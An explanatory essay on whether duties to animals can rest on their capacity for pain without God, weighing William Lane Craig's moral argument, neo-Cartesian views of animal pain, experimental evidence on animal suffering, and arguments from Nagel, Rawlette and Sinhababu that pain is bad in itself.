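# Can duties to animals rest on their awareness of pain, without God?

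## What is the dispute about?

Many people think it is wrong to hurt an animal because the animal feels pain. In *Animal Consciousness Once More* (2016), the American philosopher and Christian apologist William Lane Craig argued that any attempt to build an ethics on this idea without God is "doomed to failure".

Craig was answering a letter to his website, Reasonable Faith, from a man in Puerto Rico. The man feared that the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a 2012 statement in which a group of neuroscientists affirmed that other animals are conscious, put animals on a level with people. Craig thought the fear was misplaced, since a dog that feels an itch is still not a free agent aware of itself. But he suspected that concern for the treatment of animals, more than neuroscience, lay behind the declaration. In his view, people who lack God as a foundation for morality must base duties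 to animals on something in the animals themselves, and they will settle on awareness of pain. Craig said this basis is inadequate because some animals feel nothing, and neither do rainforests or oceans. He held that people ought to care for all of these because God gave them the Earth to look after.

That answer is short, and its reason concerns only which living things can feel. The deeper part of the argument dates from more than four years earlier.

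### The letters of 2011

In 2011 a British reader who signed himself Mark watched a lecture in which William Lane Craig belittled the physicist Stephen Hawking's competence in philosophy. Mark found it odd that Craig should then rely on Michael Murray, a philosopher with no scientific credentials, for the claim that animals other than the higher primates may be in pain but are not aware that they themselves are in pain. The claim is useful to Craig because animal suffering is a standard objection to the existence of a good God, and the objection weakens if animals do not suffer as people do. He made the claim in a debate with the philosopher Stephen Law, who complained about the claim in Secular Frontier's *William Lane Craig*.

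Mark then turned from science to ethics in his letter. He asked whether, if animals cannot experience pain, there would be anything wrong with cutting one with a knife, and whether it would matter if a slaughterhouse stunned its animals first. He thought people hold back because they know, deep down, that another sentient being would feel the cut.

Craig (2011), in *Animal Pain and the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, separated the scientific question of what animals are aware of from the philosophical question of what would follow for their treatment. He held that nobody may reject the scientific answer because it would be uncomfortable. He then granted Murray's account for the sake of argument and pointed out that, on this account, animals do feel pain and lack only the further awareness that the pain is theirs. So stunning is a good idea, and nobody should inflict pain needlessly. Up to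 this point, Craig and Mark agree about what people should do but disagree about why.

Craig could find no basis for standards in the treatment of animals on naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Animals have no duties and, in his view, no rights. A lion that kills a zebra does no wrong, so the zebra's pain cannot be all that makes it wrong for a human to do the same. Any duties must then fall on humans, but if humans are just "relatively advanced primates", who or what forbids them to hurt other animals? The theist can reply that God does, and that God's command to look after the Earth also covers insects, as well as forests and rivers, which feel no pain. On this view, we may spray mosquitoes to stop a disease, but a person who plucks the wings off flies for fun violates a God-given duty, whether or not the flies feel pain.

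Mark answered a week later on his blog, in *Animal pain and a basis for their ethical treatment on atheism* (2011). An agnostic and a vegetarian, he looked for the basis of good treatment in people's ability to understand that others have minds, foresee how an act will affect them, and imagine being in their place. He argued that most people refrain from torturing their pets because they do not want to cause pain, and that they need no objective value to stop them. He found it disconcerting that someone might refrain only because of outside pressure. In response to the view that nothing matters if there is no God, he pointed out that an atheist about to have a tooth filled does not refuse the anaesthetic on the grounds that life is pointless.

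This is a convincing explanation of why decent people treat animals decently, but a much less convincing answer to Craig, who had asked about duties. Someone who enjoys hurting cats and lacks the sympathy Mark describes has no motive to stop, and we want to know whether he is still doing wrong. Mark does not assert that he is, at least not as an objective fact. He thought the existence of objective moral values very hard to prove, and allowed that discussion with someone who still asked what was so bad about skinning a cat alive might never lead to agreement. I think the dentist example is the most promising part of his reply, if it were pushed further, because pain seems to give the person who has it a reason to want it gone, whatever the universe is like. But the example leaves open whether that pain gives anybody else a reason, let alone a duty.

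### Craig's three claims

Craig's two answers, of 2011 and 2016, contain three claims:

1. Without God, no duty to animals is objective.
2. Sentience covers too little. An ethics that rests on it leaves out animals that feel nothing, and it leaves out rainforests and oceans.
3. God's commands cover everything that sentience covers and everything that it leaves out.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. If flies feel nothing, a fly's pain cannot be the reason for sparing it, but a dog's pain could still be a reason for sparing the dog. Craig's 2016 argument from scope therefore shows at most that there is more to ethics than awareness of pain. To show that this awareness grounds no duties at all, he needs the claim about objectivity. The claim about God's commands also requires more than God's existence, since a God could exist without having commanded anything about oceans.

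*Sentience* here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, such as pain and pleasure. *Grounding* is the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. To ask what grounds a duty is to ask what makes it a duty, which is a different matter from how people find out about it or what moves them to fulfil it. (Much of Mark's reply is about what moves them.)

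Craig speaks of "values and duties", but something can be bad without anyone having broken a duty. When a deer dies slowly under a fallen tree, miles from anyone, its suffering is bad, which is a fact about value. Nobody has broken a duty, because nobody could have helped. So a person might persuade us that pain is bad in a world without God and still need to explain why that gives anyone a duty.

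Philosophers also distinguish *moral agents*, who can act for moral reasons and so can have duties, from *moral patients*, who can be wronged or have duties owed to them. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet an agent, and most people who care about animals would say that a dog is also a patient but not an agent. Whether a dog's lack of duties has any bearing on what we owe it is therefore a further question.

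*Objectively Wrong!* (Enric Gel, 2026) collects Craig's statements about what makes a duty "objective". In Craig's sense, a duty is objective if an act is right or wrong whether or not any human being believes it is. The Holocaust, for example, would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won and persuaded everyone to agree with them. This is close to *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It differs slightly because Craig's definition mentions only human beings, so a duty that depends on what God wills can count as objective. A stricter definition that ruled out dependence on any mind would be a problem for his own account.

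That account is a form of *divine command theory*, the view that an act is a moral duty because God commands it. According to Gel, Craig holds that God's character grounds what is good and bad, and God's commands ground what we must and must not do. Craig adds that the commands have to fit God's character. This is his answer to the Euthyphro dilemma, the worry that God could have commanded anything.

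### The argument behind the claims

The claim about animals is one case of an argument that Craig has defended for decades. Craig (1997), in *The Indispensability of Theological Meta-Ethical Foundations for Morality*, already held that naturalism can supply neither values nor duties, nor any final accountability for how people live. In its usual form the argument has two premises:

1. If there is no God, there are no objective moral values or duties.
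2. There are objective moral values and duties.

These premises imply that God exists. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Applied to animals, the argument is that if there is no God, torturing a dog is not objectively wrong; but it is objectively wrong; so there is a God. Someone who is very sure that torturing a dog is objectively wrong, and who accepts the first premise, ought to become a theist. An atheist who is just as sure ought to deny the first premise. An atheist who accepts the first premise has to deny that the torture is objectively wrong, however much he dislikes it. Mark comes nearest to this last position, though he is not an atheist.

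Craig's first premise is about whether anything would be good or bad, or a duty, if God did not exist. He does not intend it as an insult to unbelievers. In Reasonable Faith's *Can we be good without God*, he calls it arrogant and ignorant to say that people cannot be good without belief in God, and grants that unbelievers sometimes put Christians to shame. As Gel explains, Craig imagines a world with the same people doing the same things, but without God, and holds that it would have no moral facts. He is not relying on the idea that without a creator there would be no people to do right or wrong. When Mark points to the many irreligious Europeans who behave perfectly well, he refutes only the view that people must believe in God to be good, which Craig also rejects.

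A second confusion is partly Craig's own doing, because he treats "atheism" and "naturalism" as the same position when they are different. Some philosophers who do without God are naturalists about ethics, who hold that moral facts are natural facts, as facts about health are. Others are *non-naturalists*, who hold that moral facts are objective but are neither natural facts nor facts about God, and who often compare them to mathematical facts. Carini, in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, counts Derek Parfit and Russ Shafer-Landau among the non-naturalists, along with Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical defender of animals, who held a quite different view of morality for much of his career. If Craig could prove that no description of the natural world, however complete, is enough to establish a duty, these philosophers would agree with him and still see no need for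 God. The first premise therefore has to rule out their position as well.

In a naturalist reply to Craig, Gel draws on Aristotle to argue that human beings have a nature with its own ends, and that what helps them flourish as human beings is objectively good for them, with or without God. If that is right, the first premise is false. But Craig had asked why human flourishing should count for more than that of guinea pigs, and Gel answers that promoting guinea pigs' flourishing is not a necessary part of a good human life. Looking after them may be good because it exercises patience and care, or because it feeds one's family, but "certainly not because of anything to do with guinea pigs" as such. Even if there are objective duties without God, then, an animal's pain might not be what grounds them.

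### What professional philosophers believe

Many philosophers accept Craig's second premise but not his conclusion. PhilPapers sent its latest survey, in 2020, to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. In the *Survey Results*, 67% of those who answered the question about God accept or lean toward atheism and 19% theism. On morality, 62% accept or lean toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. Even if every theist were a realist, there would still be about 730 realists who are not theists, more than twice the number of theists in the survey.

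A narrower question, put to fewer people, was about what kind of thing morality is. Naturalist realism was chosen by 32% and non-naturalism by 27%, so non-naturalism, which Craig leaves out when he talks of "the naturalist", is nearly as popular as the position he attacks. Divine command theory was not among the listed answers, and some of the non-naturalists may be theists. When asked for the strongest argument for God's existence, 9% named the moral argument.

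None of this proves Craig wrong. Among philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on such arguments, 78% endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other respondents. The arguments may be better than outsiders suppose, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and we can't tell which from the survey. But its results are evidence against the view that objective morality without God is an eccentric position.

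The survey also asked which groups have at least some conscious members:

| Group | Accept or lean toward | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |

Consciousness is broader than sentience, since a fly might consciously see the room without anything feeling good or bad to it. So even fewer people may think that flies can feel pain.

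## Which animals are aware of pain, and which kind of awareness matters?

Craig's claim that a dog in pain is not aware of being in pain comes from Michael Murray's book *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* (2008). Murray considered several explanations for why a good God would let animals suffer for hundreds of millions of years before people existed. One was that animals may not suffer in a way that counts as evil.

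Craig (2025), in *What Should One Say to Darwin about Animal Suffering?*, still defends a version of this answer. Following Murray, he distinguishes three levels:

1. A harmful stimulus produces signals in the nervous system, and the animal avoids it. This is *nociception*, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without any feeling.
2. The animal has an experience of pain.
3. The animal is aware that it is itself having that experience. This is *self-aware pain*.

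Craig puts insects and spiders at the first level, and dogs, cats and mice at the second. He thinks only human beings, and perhaps the humanoid primates, reach the third, because only they are aware of themselves. He concludes that animal suffering is "of a wholly different character than ours".

The biologist Jerry Coyne objected, in *William Lane Craig argues that animals can’t feel pain* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), that there is no difference between feeling pain and being aware that you feel it. He is right in one sense of "aware", since anyone who feels a pain is aware of it. But thinking "I am the one in pain" takes some idea of oneself, and a dog could be aware of its pain without that thought. Craig himself blurred the distinction in his debate with Stephen Law, where he first said that animals are not aware that they are in pain and then said "They are not aware of pain", which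 would leave a dog with nothing but nociception.

Murray and Glenn Ross set out a longer list of possibilities in a 2006 article, which Keltz (2019) quotes in *Neo-Thomism and the Problem of Animal Suffering*. Animals might have sensations that feel like nothing, or lack the kind of thought that makes a sensation felt. They might feel pain without being aware of themselves as feeling it, which is Craig's view. Or they might be unable to mind it. Philosophers call these views *neo-Cartesian*, after René Descartes, whose philosophy seems to imply that animals have no conscious experience. Murray claims only that one of them may be true for all we know, and that this is enough to weaken the case against God. Keltz, who is also defending theism, reports that few scholars, including theists, have found these views convincing.

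### Could animal pain be like blindsight?

Some people with brain damage report that they are blind but still steer around obstacles. Murray (2009) writes in *Animal Suffering* that some can also point to objects and even catch balls. Their brains use what their eyes take in, but they have no experience of seeing. Murray suggests that animals might similarly have "blindpain", showing all the behaviour of pain without feeling it.

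In *Animal Pain Re-visited*, Murray (2014) uses the *higher-order thought theory* of consciousness to support the comparison. On this theory, a creature feels a mental state only if it also has the thought that it is itself in that state. A person with blindsight detects the obstacle but lacks the thought that he is seeing it. Animals may be unable to have such thoughts, which require a concept of oneself. In that case they never feel pain, even when they yelp. If only felt pain is bad, and we cannot tell whether animals have these thoughts, we cannot tell whether their pain is bad.

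Murray appealed to a 2011 article by Hakwan Lau and David Rosenthal, who defend the theory and think that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, produces these higher-order thoughts in people. When the blogger Mark Jones asked Rosenthal about this, Rosenthal replied that his theory separates a pain's painful quality from awareness of the pain, and that Murray had confused the two. A pain that nobody is aware of can still spoil enjoyment, seize attention and disrupt the body, and Rosenthal counts that as suffering. He added that researchers had studied the question only in primates, so other animals might produce the same awareness with another part of the brain.

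Some people will doubt that there can be suffering nobody feels. If a pain feels like nothing, it is hard to see whom it hurts, and its effects on attention and health seem bad for other reasons. Rosenthal's point about the brain is harder for Murray to answer, because it undercuts his only physical evidence that animals lack these thoughts.

In his review of *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw*, the philosopher Mylan Engel (2009) pointed out that human babies feel pain although they cannot form higher-order thoughts, and he took this as a reason to reject the theory. Its defenders could reply that the thought is much simpler than the words "I am in pain" suggest, so simple that a baby can have it, but then a dog might have it too.

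Craig, in any case, cannot make use of blindpain, since he grants that dogs feel pain.

### Could animals feel pain without minding it?

Murray's other main suggestion is that animals may feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Some experiences, like seeing red, feel neither good nor bad. In the 1940s and 1950s surgeons removed parts of the prefrontal cortex from some patients with chronic pain, and a few of them said afterwards that they still felt the pain but that it "did not bother them". The prefrontal cortex was the last part of the mammalian brain to evolve. If most animals lack it, they may also lack whatever makes pain unpleasant.

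Two people who made videos criticizing Craig asked neuroscientists whether other mammals have a prefrontal cortex, and all of them said yes. Murray answered that anatomists disagree about what counts as one. Early in the twentieth century, they identified it by a layer of granular cells that only humans and higher primates have. Some later anatomists identified it by its connections to the thalamus, and by that definition other mammals have one too. Murray also argued that the human prefrontal cortex is very different from any other, and that animals may not use theirs for the same purposes.

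The video makers replied on Stephen Law's blog, in *Post by Phil and Monica H.* (2014). They pointed out that, even according to one of the papers Murray cites for the narrow definition, rats have a prefrontal cortex if the term covers the orbital and cingulate areas, and that Murray never showed that his lobotomy patients had lost only the areas that rats lack. They also pointed out that if the human prefrontal cortex is as different from any other as Murray claims, the effects of injuring it are a poor guide to what a healthy dog feels. The same problem arises if animals use theirs for other purposes, as he suggests they may.

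The evidence from human patients is weak as well. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of operations on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region active when people are in pain. Most of the early studies had no proper control group. The only two that measured a patient's response to painful heat or cold after the operation found that the pain became more intense and unpleasant.

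Feinstein and his colleagues then tested a man known as Roger. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90% of his insula and all of his amygdala, regions that many neuroscientists had linked to the unpleasantness of pain. If people need these regions to mind pain, Roger should not have minded it much. On four separate days, the experimenters put his hand in water at 0 °C, behind a curtain so that he could not see it, and told him to keep it there as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, while 29 healthy men had averaged 185 seconds. He rated the pain at the top of the scale on three of the four days, and on one of them he shouted "I want it out!" In warm water he reported no pain and made jokes. Roger was 55 and the other men were 29 on average, so the comparison is rough. But one patient who suffers without these regions is enough to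 show that suffering does not require them.

Roger's case became the critics' main evidence against neo-Cartesianism. In *Against Neo-Cartesianism* (2021), Halper, Williford and colleagues argue that brains can keep up an important function after losing the structures that normally perform it, so an animal's lack of some human brain structure is poor evidence that it cannot suffer. In a passage that appears in Freethought Blogs' *How animals feel pain* (2021), they also use Roger's case to show that even fairly sophisticated self-awareness does not need the prefrontal cortex. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues had found his self-awareness largely intact in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (2012). In one test, they rubbed black eye shadow on his nose and showed him a mirror 15 minutes later.

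This second use of Roger's case goes too far, because the study of him concerns damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026), damage to a different part, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, tends to go with poor awareness of one's own impairments. So Craig may be right that some kinds of self-awareness depend on this part of the brain in people. Roger's case is much better evidence about suffering than about those kinds of self-awareness.

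Some people feel pain without minding it. Doctors call this condition *pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. These patients can recognise a painful stimulus, but their emotional and behavioural responses are strikingly weak, which makes them a bad model for animals. A dog with a broken leg whimpers, guards the leg and snaps at anyone who touches it. We would expect it to react much less if its pain were like theirs.

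### Does evolution make pain behaviour worthless as evidence?

The philosopher Calum Miller thinks that such behaviour tells us very little. Nursing a wound helps an animal to survive, so evolution would produce wound-nursing whether or not the animal felt anything. In his terms, evolution "screens off" the behaviour from the pain. If F is the hypothesis that the animal feels pain, B is its behaviour and E is the fact that it evolved, then

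P(F | E and B) = P(F | E).

Once we know that an animal evolved, seeing it nurse its wounds should not change how likely we think it is to feel pain.

Some invented figures show what this requires. Suppose we begin by thinking it 50% likely that dogs feel pain, and that a dog which feels pain has a 90% chance of nursing an injured paw. What we should think after seeing a dog nurse its paw depends on how likely an unfeeling dog would be to do the same:

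| Chance that an unfeeling dog nurses its paw | Probability that dogs feel pain, after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 50% |
| 60% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% |
| 30% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% |

Miller's equation holds only in the top row, where feeling makes no difference to what the dog is likely to do. The survival value of nursing wounds explains why evolution would favour animals that do it, but leaves open whether evolution could just as easily build such animals without feeling, so it doesn't show that the top row is the right one. Veit's *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness* answers doubts about whether consciousness is an adaptation. If it is one, it presumably does something for the animals that have it. Miller points out that many philosophers deny that feelings cause behaviour at all, but if they are right, feelings don't cause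 behaviour in people either.

Human pain behaviour evolved too, since wincing, limping and calling for help kept our ancestors alive. By this reasoning, a neighbour's screams would be no evidence that he is in pain. Lynch (2012), reviewing Murray's book, made the same objection to neo-Cartesian arguments in general, which he thought could imply that humans are unfeeling zombies as easily as that animals are. We believe the neighbour is in pain because we know from our own experience that such screams can come with pain, his brain is built like ours, and we know of nothing about him that would take the feeling away. The theologian Bethany Sollereder told Christianity Today that we understand all suffering by analogy in this way, and that the analogy extends to animals with similar brains and behaviour.

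Miller treats brains as a separate argument, which he also finds inconclusive. Nobody knows which features of a brain produce suffering, and other animals differ from us in the size of the prefrontal cortex, and perhaps in their types of cell and brain chemistry. But behaviour and anatomy may together be strong evidence even if each is weak alone. A patient under anaesthetic has a human brain and is in no pain, and an actor can scream without being hurt, yet we do not doubt that a man screaming with a newly broken leg is in pain. The differences Miller lists are a good reason to be less sure of a dog's pain than of a neighbour's, but he has not shown that any of them removes suffering, and he thinks animals probably do feel pain. He also thinks we should spare them in case they do, just as nobody should blow up a building that may have someone inside.

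### What the experiments found

Some behaviour is poor evidence that an animal feels pain. Craig, citing the philosopher Jonathan Birch, notes that a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid things, and so can a rat's spinal cord after it has been cut off from the brain. If a severed spinal cord can learn to avoid a shock, such learning does not prove that an animal feels the shock. More flexible behaviour is better evidence, especially when an animal gives up something it likes to get relief.

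Rats normally prefer a sweet drink to one that contains a painkiller. After experimenters gave rats arthritis, the rats switched to the painkiller, which in one case was the opioid fentanyl. They probably didn't switch just because they enjoyed the drug, since we would then expect healthy rats to choose it too. Miller suggests that the rat's brain processes pain signals as a sign of injury and makes the rat seek whatever reduces them, without any suffering. This is possible, but it would mean that these signals do nearly everything in the rat that pain does in us, except hurt. Phil and Monica H. add that nobody has shown people with blindsight changing their preferences in a comparable way. Mostly these people do somewhat better than chance in visual tests.

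Another experiment bears on whether rats mind pain. Rats usually prefer the dark, but when experimenters made their paws hypersensitive and applied a painful stimulus whenever they were in the dark part of a box, they spent more time in the light. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex went back into the dark. Roger's case is a reason not to say that this region simply is where pain becomes unpleasant. Still, the rats with brain damage behaved as Murray's lobotomy patients might have, unlike the rats without it.

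The evidence extends to birds and fish. Chickens also seek out painkillers. Michel's *Fish and Microchips* describes an experiment in which fish injected with a harmful chemical left an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare one contained a strong painkiller. In another study, fish spent months avoiding the places where they had been hooked. Bony fish such as trout have nociceptors, the nerve fibres that respond to damage, but sharks and rays seem to have none.

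No fish has a neocortex, the outer part of the brain that many scientists consider necessary for pain in humans. In the University of Texas at Arlington's *Do fish feel pain?* (2021), Phil Halper compared denying that fish feel pain on this ground to concluding that fish cannot swim because they have no arms and legs. Michel thinks such replies would justify attributing pain too widely. In the nineteenth century, physiologists put acid on the thigh of a decapitated frog, and it tried to rub the acid off with its foot. When they cut off that foot, the frog eventually used the other one. If pain can occur in any sort of nervous system, it is hard to say why that frog was not in pain. Michel doubts that either side in the dispute over fish will ever convince the other. Roger is not much help here, because he lost much of his brain but kept much of his neocortex, including most of the areas that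 register touch. So the case for pain in fish is weaker than the case for pain in mammals, but it is not negligible.

Recent expert opinion follows roughly the same order. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which appears in SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive* (2024), affirms "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates. The declaration covers consciousness in general, so it does not settle which animals feel pain. Craig is closer to this mainstream than his critics sometimes suggest, because in 2025 he thought it plausible that felt experience begins with the vertebrates.

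Whether animals are self-aware remains in dispute. Some animals other than primates have passed the mirror test, and dolphins will opt out of a trial when they do not know enough to complete it. But an animal could recognise its body in a mirror without ever thinking that it is in pain, and an animal that fails the test could still have some simpler sense of itself. Craig's claim that dogs and cats lack self-aware pain could be true, but he states it with more confidence than the evidence allows.

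### Does pain matter less without the thought "I am in pain"?

If Craig is right, no dog ever has this thought, but babies probably don't have it either. According to Philippi and colleagues, most infants recognise themselves in a mirror at around 18 months. That is a rough test, but it would be surprising if a newborn could already think of its pain as its own. If only self-aware pain mattered, a surgeon who operated on a newborn without an anaesthetic would not wrong it by hurting it, which very few people could believe.

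A baby who is certain to die within a week, long before it could become self-aware, should still have painkillers. So if a defender of Craig says that the baby is different because it will grow up to be self-aware, that doesn't explain why its pain is bad now, though it may explain why it is worse to kill a baby than a dog. Others might say that a baby matters more than a dog because it is human. Even so, we want to spare the baby the pain itself, which is bad for the baby even if it has no thought about whose pain it is.

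Murray also wondered whether pain matters if it leaves no trace in later life. He imagined a drug that keeps a patient conscious during an operation and then erases the memory of it. Roger's case is close to this, because his illness left him with amnesia so severe that the experimenters had to repeat their instructions every 30 seconds. His amnesia did not make his pain in the cold water any less terrible, and it would have been cruel to hold his hand there on the grounds that he would soon forget.

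Self-awareness can make pain worse. A person can dread an operation for weeks, or lie awake wondering what a new pain means for his children. But self-awareness can also make pain easier to bear. Roger, who is diabetic, told his interviewer that pricking his finger for a blood test hurts but does not bother him as much, because he has to do it. A dog at the vet's cannot comfort itself this way, since it does not know what the needle is for. So an animal's lack of self-awareness does not show that its pain is always milder than ours, or that it matters less while it lasts.

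Craig treats felt pain as important enough to restrict what we may do. He wrote in 2011 that second-level pain "should not be needlessly inflicted", though he later called it one of Murray's "strongest points" that animals lack a first-person perspective on their pain. He can consistently say that such pain is less bad than human pain, and so counts less against God's goodness, but not that it is too slight to matter in how we treat animals. Craig bases the duty on God's command, but on his own account God forbids causing needless pain of the kind a cow can feel, whether or not the cow knows that the pain is its own.

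## Is pain bad whether or not God exists?

Mark's dentist example is about what people would do, so a sceptic could say that the atheist who accepts an anaesthetic has a strong preference but no reason for it, though that is hard to believe. In a 1979 lecture, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked anyone tempted by such scepticism to look from the outside at a person about to put his hand on a hot stove, and to try not to judge that he has a reason to stop. If we can't avoid that judgement, pain is at least bad for whoever feels it, whether or not God exists.

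Mark wanted to show more. In *Animal pain and a basis for their ethical treatment on atheism*, he argued that pain matters to others just as ours matters to us, so the way we treat them "really does matter". But something can matter to somebody without mattering in any further sense. The result of a football match matters to the fans, but most other people have no reason to care who wins. If pain is like that, a dental patient has a reason to want the anaesthetic, but the dentist has none unless he likes the patient or hopes to be paid. If pain is bad, and not only bad for whoever feels it, everyone has a reason to want it to stop. Philosophers call a reason *agent-neutral* if it applies to everyone, and *agent-relative* if it applies only to people with some special connection to the thing, such as the patient's connection to his own toothache.

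### From "bad for him" to "bad"

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, argued that pain is bad in the agent-neutral sense. The title refers to the standpoint people take up when they think about the world without giving their own place in it any special importance. Together with the earlier lecture, the book supplies an argument with five premises:

1. Someone in pain has a reason to want it to stop, and other people can recognise that he has.
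2. From the detached standpoint, we can conceive of reasons that apply only to the person in pain, and also of reasons that apply to everyone. Nothing rules out the latter in advance.
3. What the person in pain finds bad is the pain itself. The thought that it is *his* pain is no essential part of how bad he finds it.
4. So the judgement we should take over from him, when we consider his pain from the detached standpoint, is "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."
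5. We have no good reason to reject that judgement.

Nagel concludes that the most reasonable view is that pain is bad, whoever has it. He doesn't claim to have proved this. Someone can deny it without contradicting himself, but he must then hold the strange view that he has a reason to take an aspirin for his headache, yet there is no reason for him to have one. Nagel also imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands that he and the groaning man in the next bed each have a reason to take a painkiller for their own pain. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to get one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own.

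The third premise matters a great deal for animals. Nagel says he could still grasp the badness of his pain if he lost all idea of himself as distinct from other people. If so, a dog that has never had such an idea can find its pain just as bad. McMahan adds in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that intense pain can fill a person's mind so completely that it drives out self-conscious thoughts.

But this premise supports Nagel's conclusion less than he supposes. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objected that everyone's pain may be equally awful without giving everyone a reason to want it to stop. That would follow only if the awfulness were agent-neutral, which Nagel had not shown. In the terms Christine Korsgaard uses to discuss Nagel, relief might be "Good-For" each sufferer without being "Good-Absolutely". When we gag at the smell of rotting meat, we are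 thinking about the meat and not about ourselves, but the meat is disgusting only relative to us, since it doesn't disgust vultures. In the same way, the badness of the patient's pain may be relative to him even if he isn't thinking of himself when he finds it bad.

Pain differs from rotting meat in a way that helps Nagel. A vulture and a person can smell the same meat and react differently, but only the patient feels his toothache, and he finds it horrible. This removes the usual reason for calling something "bad for him" rather than simply "bad", though it doesn't prove that limiting the claim in this way is a mistake.

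Nagel could think of only two things that would overturn the fifth premise. One is a proof that agent-neutral values are impossible, and he knew of none. The other is a cosmic order in which pain's role makes it good, or at least neutral. Even if God has a good purpose for pain, the pain may still be bad in itself, just as the pain of having a tooth filled is bad even though the filling justifies it. Theists who say that God has good reasons for allowing animals to suffer usually agree that the suffering is bad, since otherwise God would hardly need a reason.

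A different worry is that nothing matters when viewed from far enough away. In a 2001 debate quoted in Internet Infidels' *Do Atheists Need a Moral Theory to be Moral Realists?* (2012), Craig said that without God, human beings are accidental by-products of nature on "an infinitesimal speck of dust". Nagel admits that the detached standpoint tempts people to conclude that nothing has value. He answers that anyone viewing the world from outside still has to take account of what it is like for the creatures inside it. The agony of some of the Earth's inhabitants is as much a fact about the planet as its size and age.

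All of this assumes that there are real reasons, and Craig would say that without God there are none. Philosophers who think that pain is bad in a world without God therefore need to explain what makes it bad.

### Is badness something we feel?

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette thinks that we observe badness whenever something hurts. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), she imagines a scientist listing all the qualities found in human experience. After writing down the colours, sounds and smells, he is left with one quality that he can describe only as "good" and another that he can describe only as "bad". In her view, being bad in itself, apart from any effects, is just having that second quality, and we would have no idea what badness was if we had never felt it.

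This account is naturalist because feelings are part of the natural world. It also makes the badness of pain objective, because a burn hurts whatever anyone believes about it. Sinhababu (2024) points out in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that experience is "subjective" only in that it occurs inside a mind. Facts about it do not depend on anyone's attitude towards it.

Some philosophers think the badness of pain comes from an attitude. Sharon Street thinks it comes from creatures in pain taking the sensation as a reason to stop it. Korsgaard observes that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can make pain less horrible even though the sensations stay the same. Rawlette replies that pain normally has two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, and that the feeling can fade while the sensation remains. She denies that the feeling of badness is just a plan to get away, because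 newborn babies suffer and cannot form plans.

She also cites the work of Paul Brand, who tried to protect leprosy patients with no feeling in their hands and feet. He made gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were harming themselves, but the patients carried on, even at the risk of losing a finger or toe. Brand then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette takes this as evidence that the brain needs a signal that is itself bad. The experiments are certainly evidence that pain motivates people in a way that a mere warning does not, but they don't show whether it also gives them, or anyone else, a reason to act.

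In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu reaches a similar view by asking which moral beliefs we can trust. People disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must often produce false ones. He argues that introspection is a reliable guide to what our experiences are like, that it shows us that pleasure is good, and that no other source of moral belief is independently reliable. If he is right about pleasure, introspection should show us just as clearly that pain is bad.

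Rawlette and Sinhababu are *hedonists*, who think that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves. Rawlette accepts that even a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, although she thinks its badness in other respects far outweighs this. Someone can agree that pain is bad without being a hedonist, and Nagel is an example.

### Moore's open question

In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of "good" (Rawlette discusses it at length in her dissertation, Hewitt (2008), *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*). Suppose that "good" just means "pleasant". Then asking "Is pleasure good?" should be as silly as asking "Is what is pleasant pleasant?" But people can seriously wonder whether pleasure is good, so the two words must differ in meaning. Moore thought that every other definition would fail in the same way. For pain, the question is "I know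 that this is unpleasant, but is it bad?"

Rawlette thinks this question seems open only because "good" and "bad" have several uses. The pleasant taste of cough medicine is bad if it tempts a child to drink the whole bottle. An ascetic who calls all pleasure bad may mean that it always makes us lose something more important. She thinks the question is no longer open once we set aside what a feeling leads to and what it is a sign of. If someone told us that unpleasant feelings were "intrinsically good in every way", we would suspect that he was using the words to mean something else.

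She is probably right, provided that "bad" means bad for the one who has the feeling. But it is still an open question whether a stranger's toothache gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. The man in the burns ward asks this question, and Nagel calls it crazy but doesn't accuse him of misunderstanding the word "pain". So Rawlette's definition may establish that pain is bad for the patient, which the dentist example already made hard to deny, without establishing that it is bad, period.

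A naturalist could also give up the claim about meaning. "Water" does not mean "H2O", since people used the word for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, but water is still H2O. In the same way, badness might be the felt quality of pain. Sinhababu says that he is trying to discover moral truth empirically, and Moore's test cannot refute such a discovery. But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and a naturalist needs evidence that the unpleasantness of pain is itself what gives other people a reason to want it to stop.

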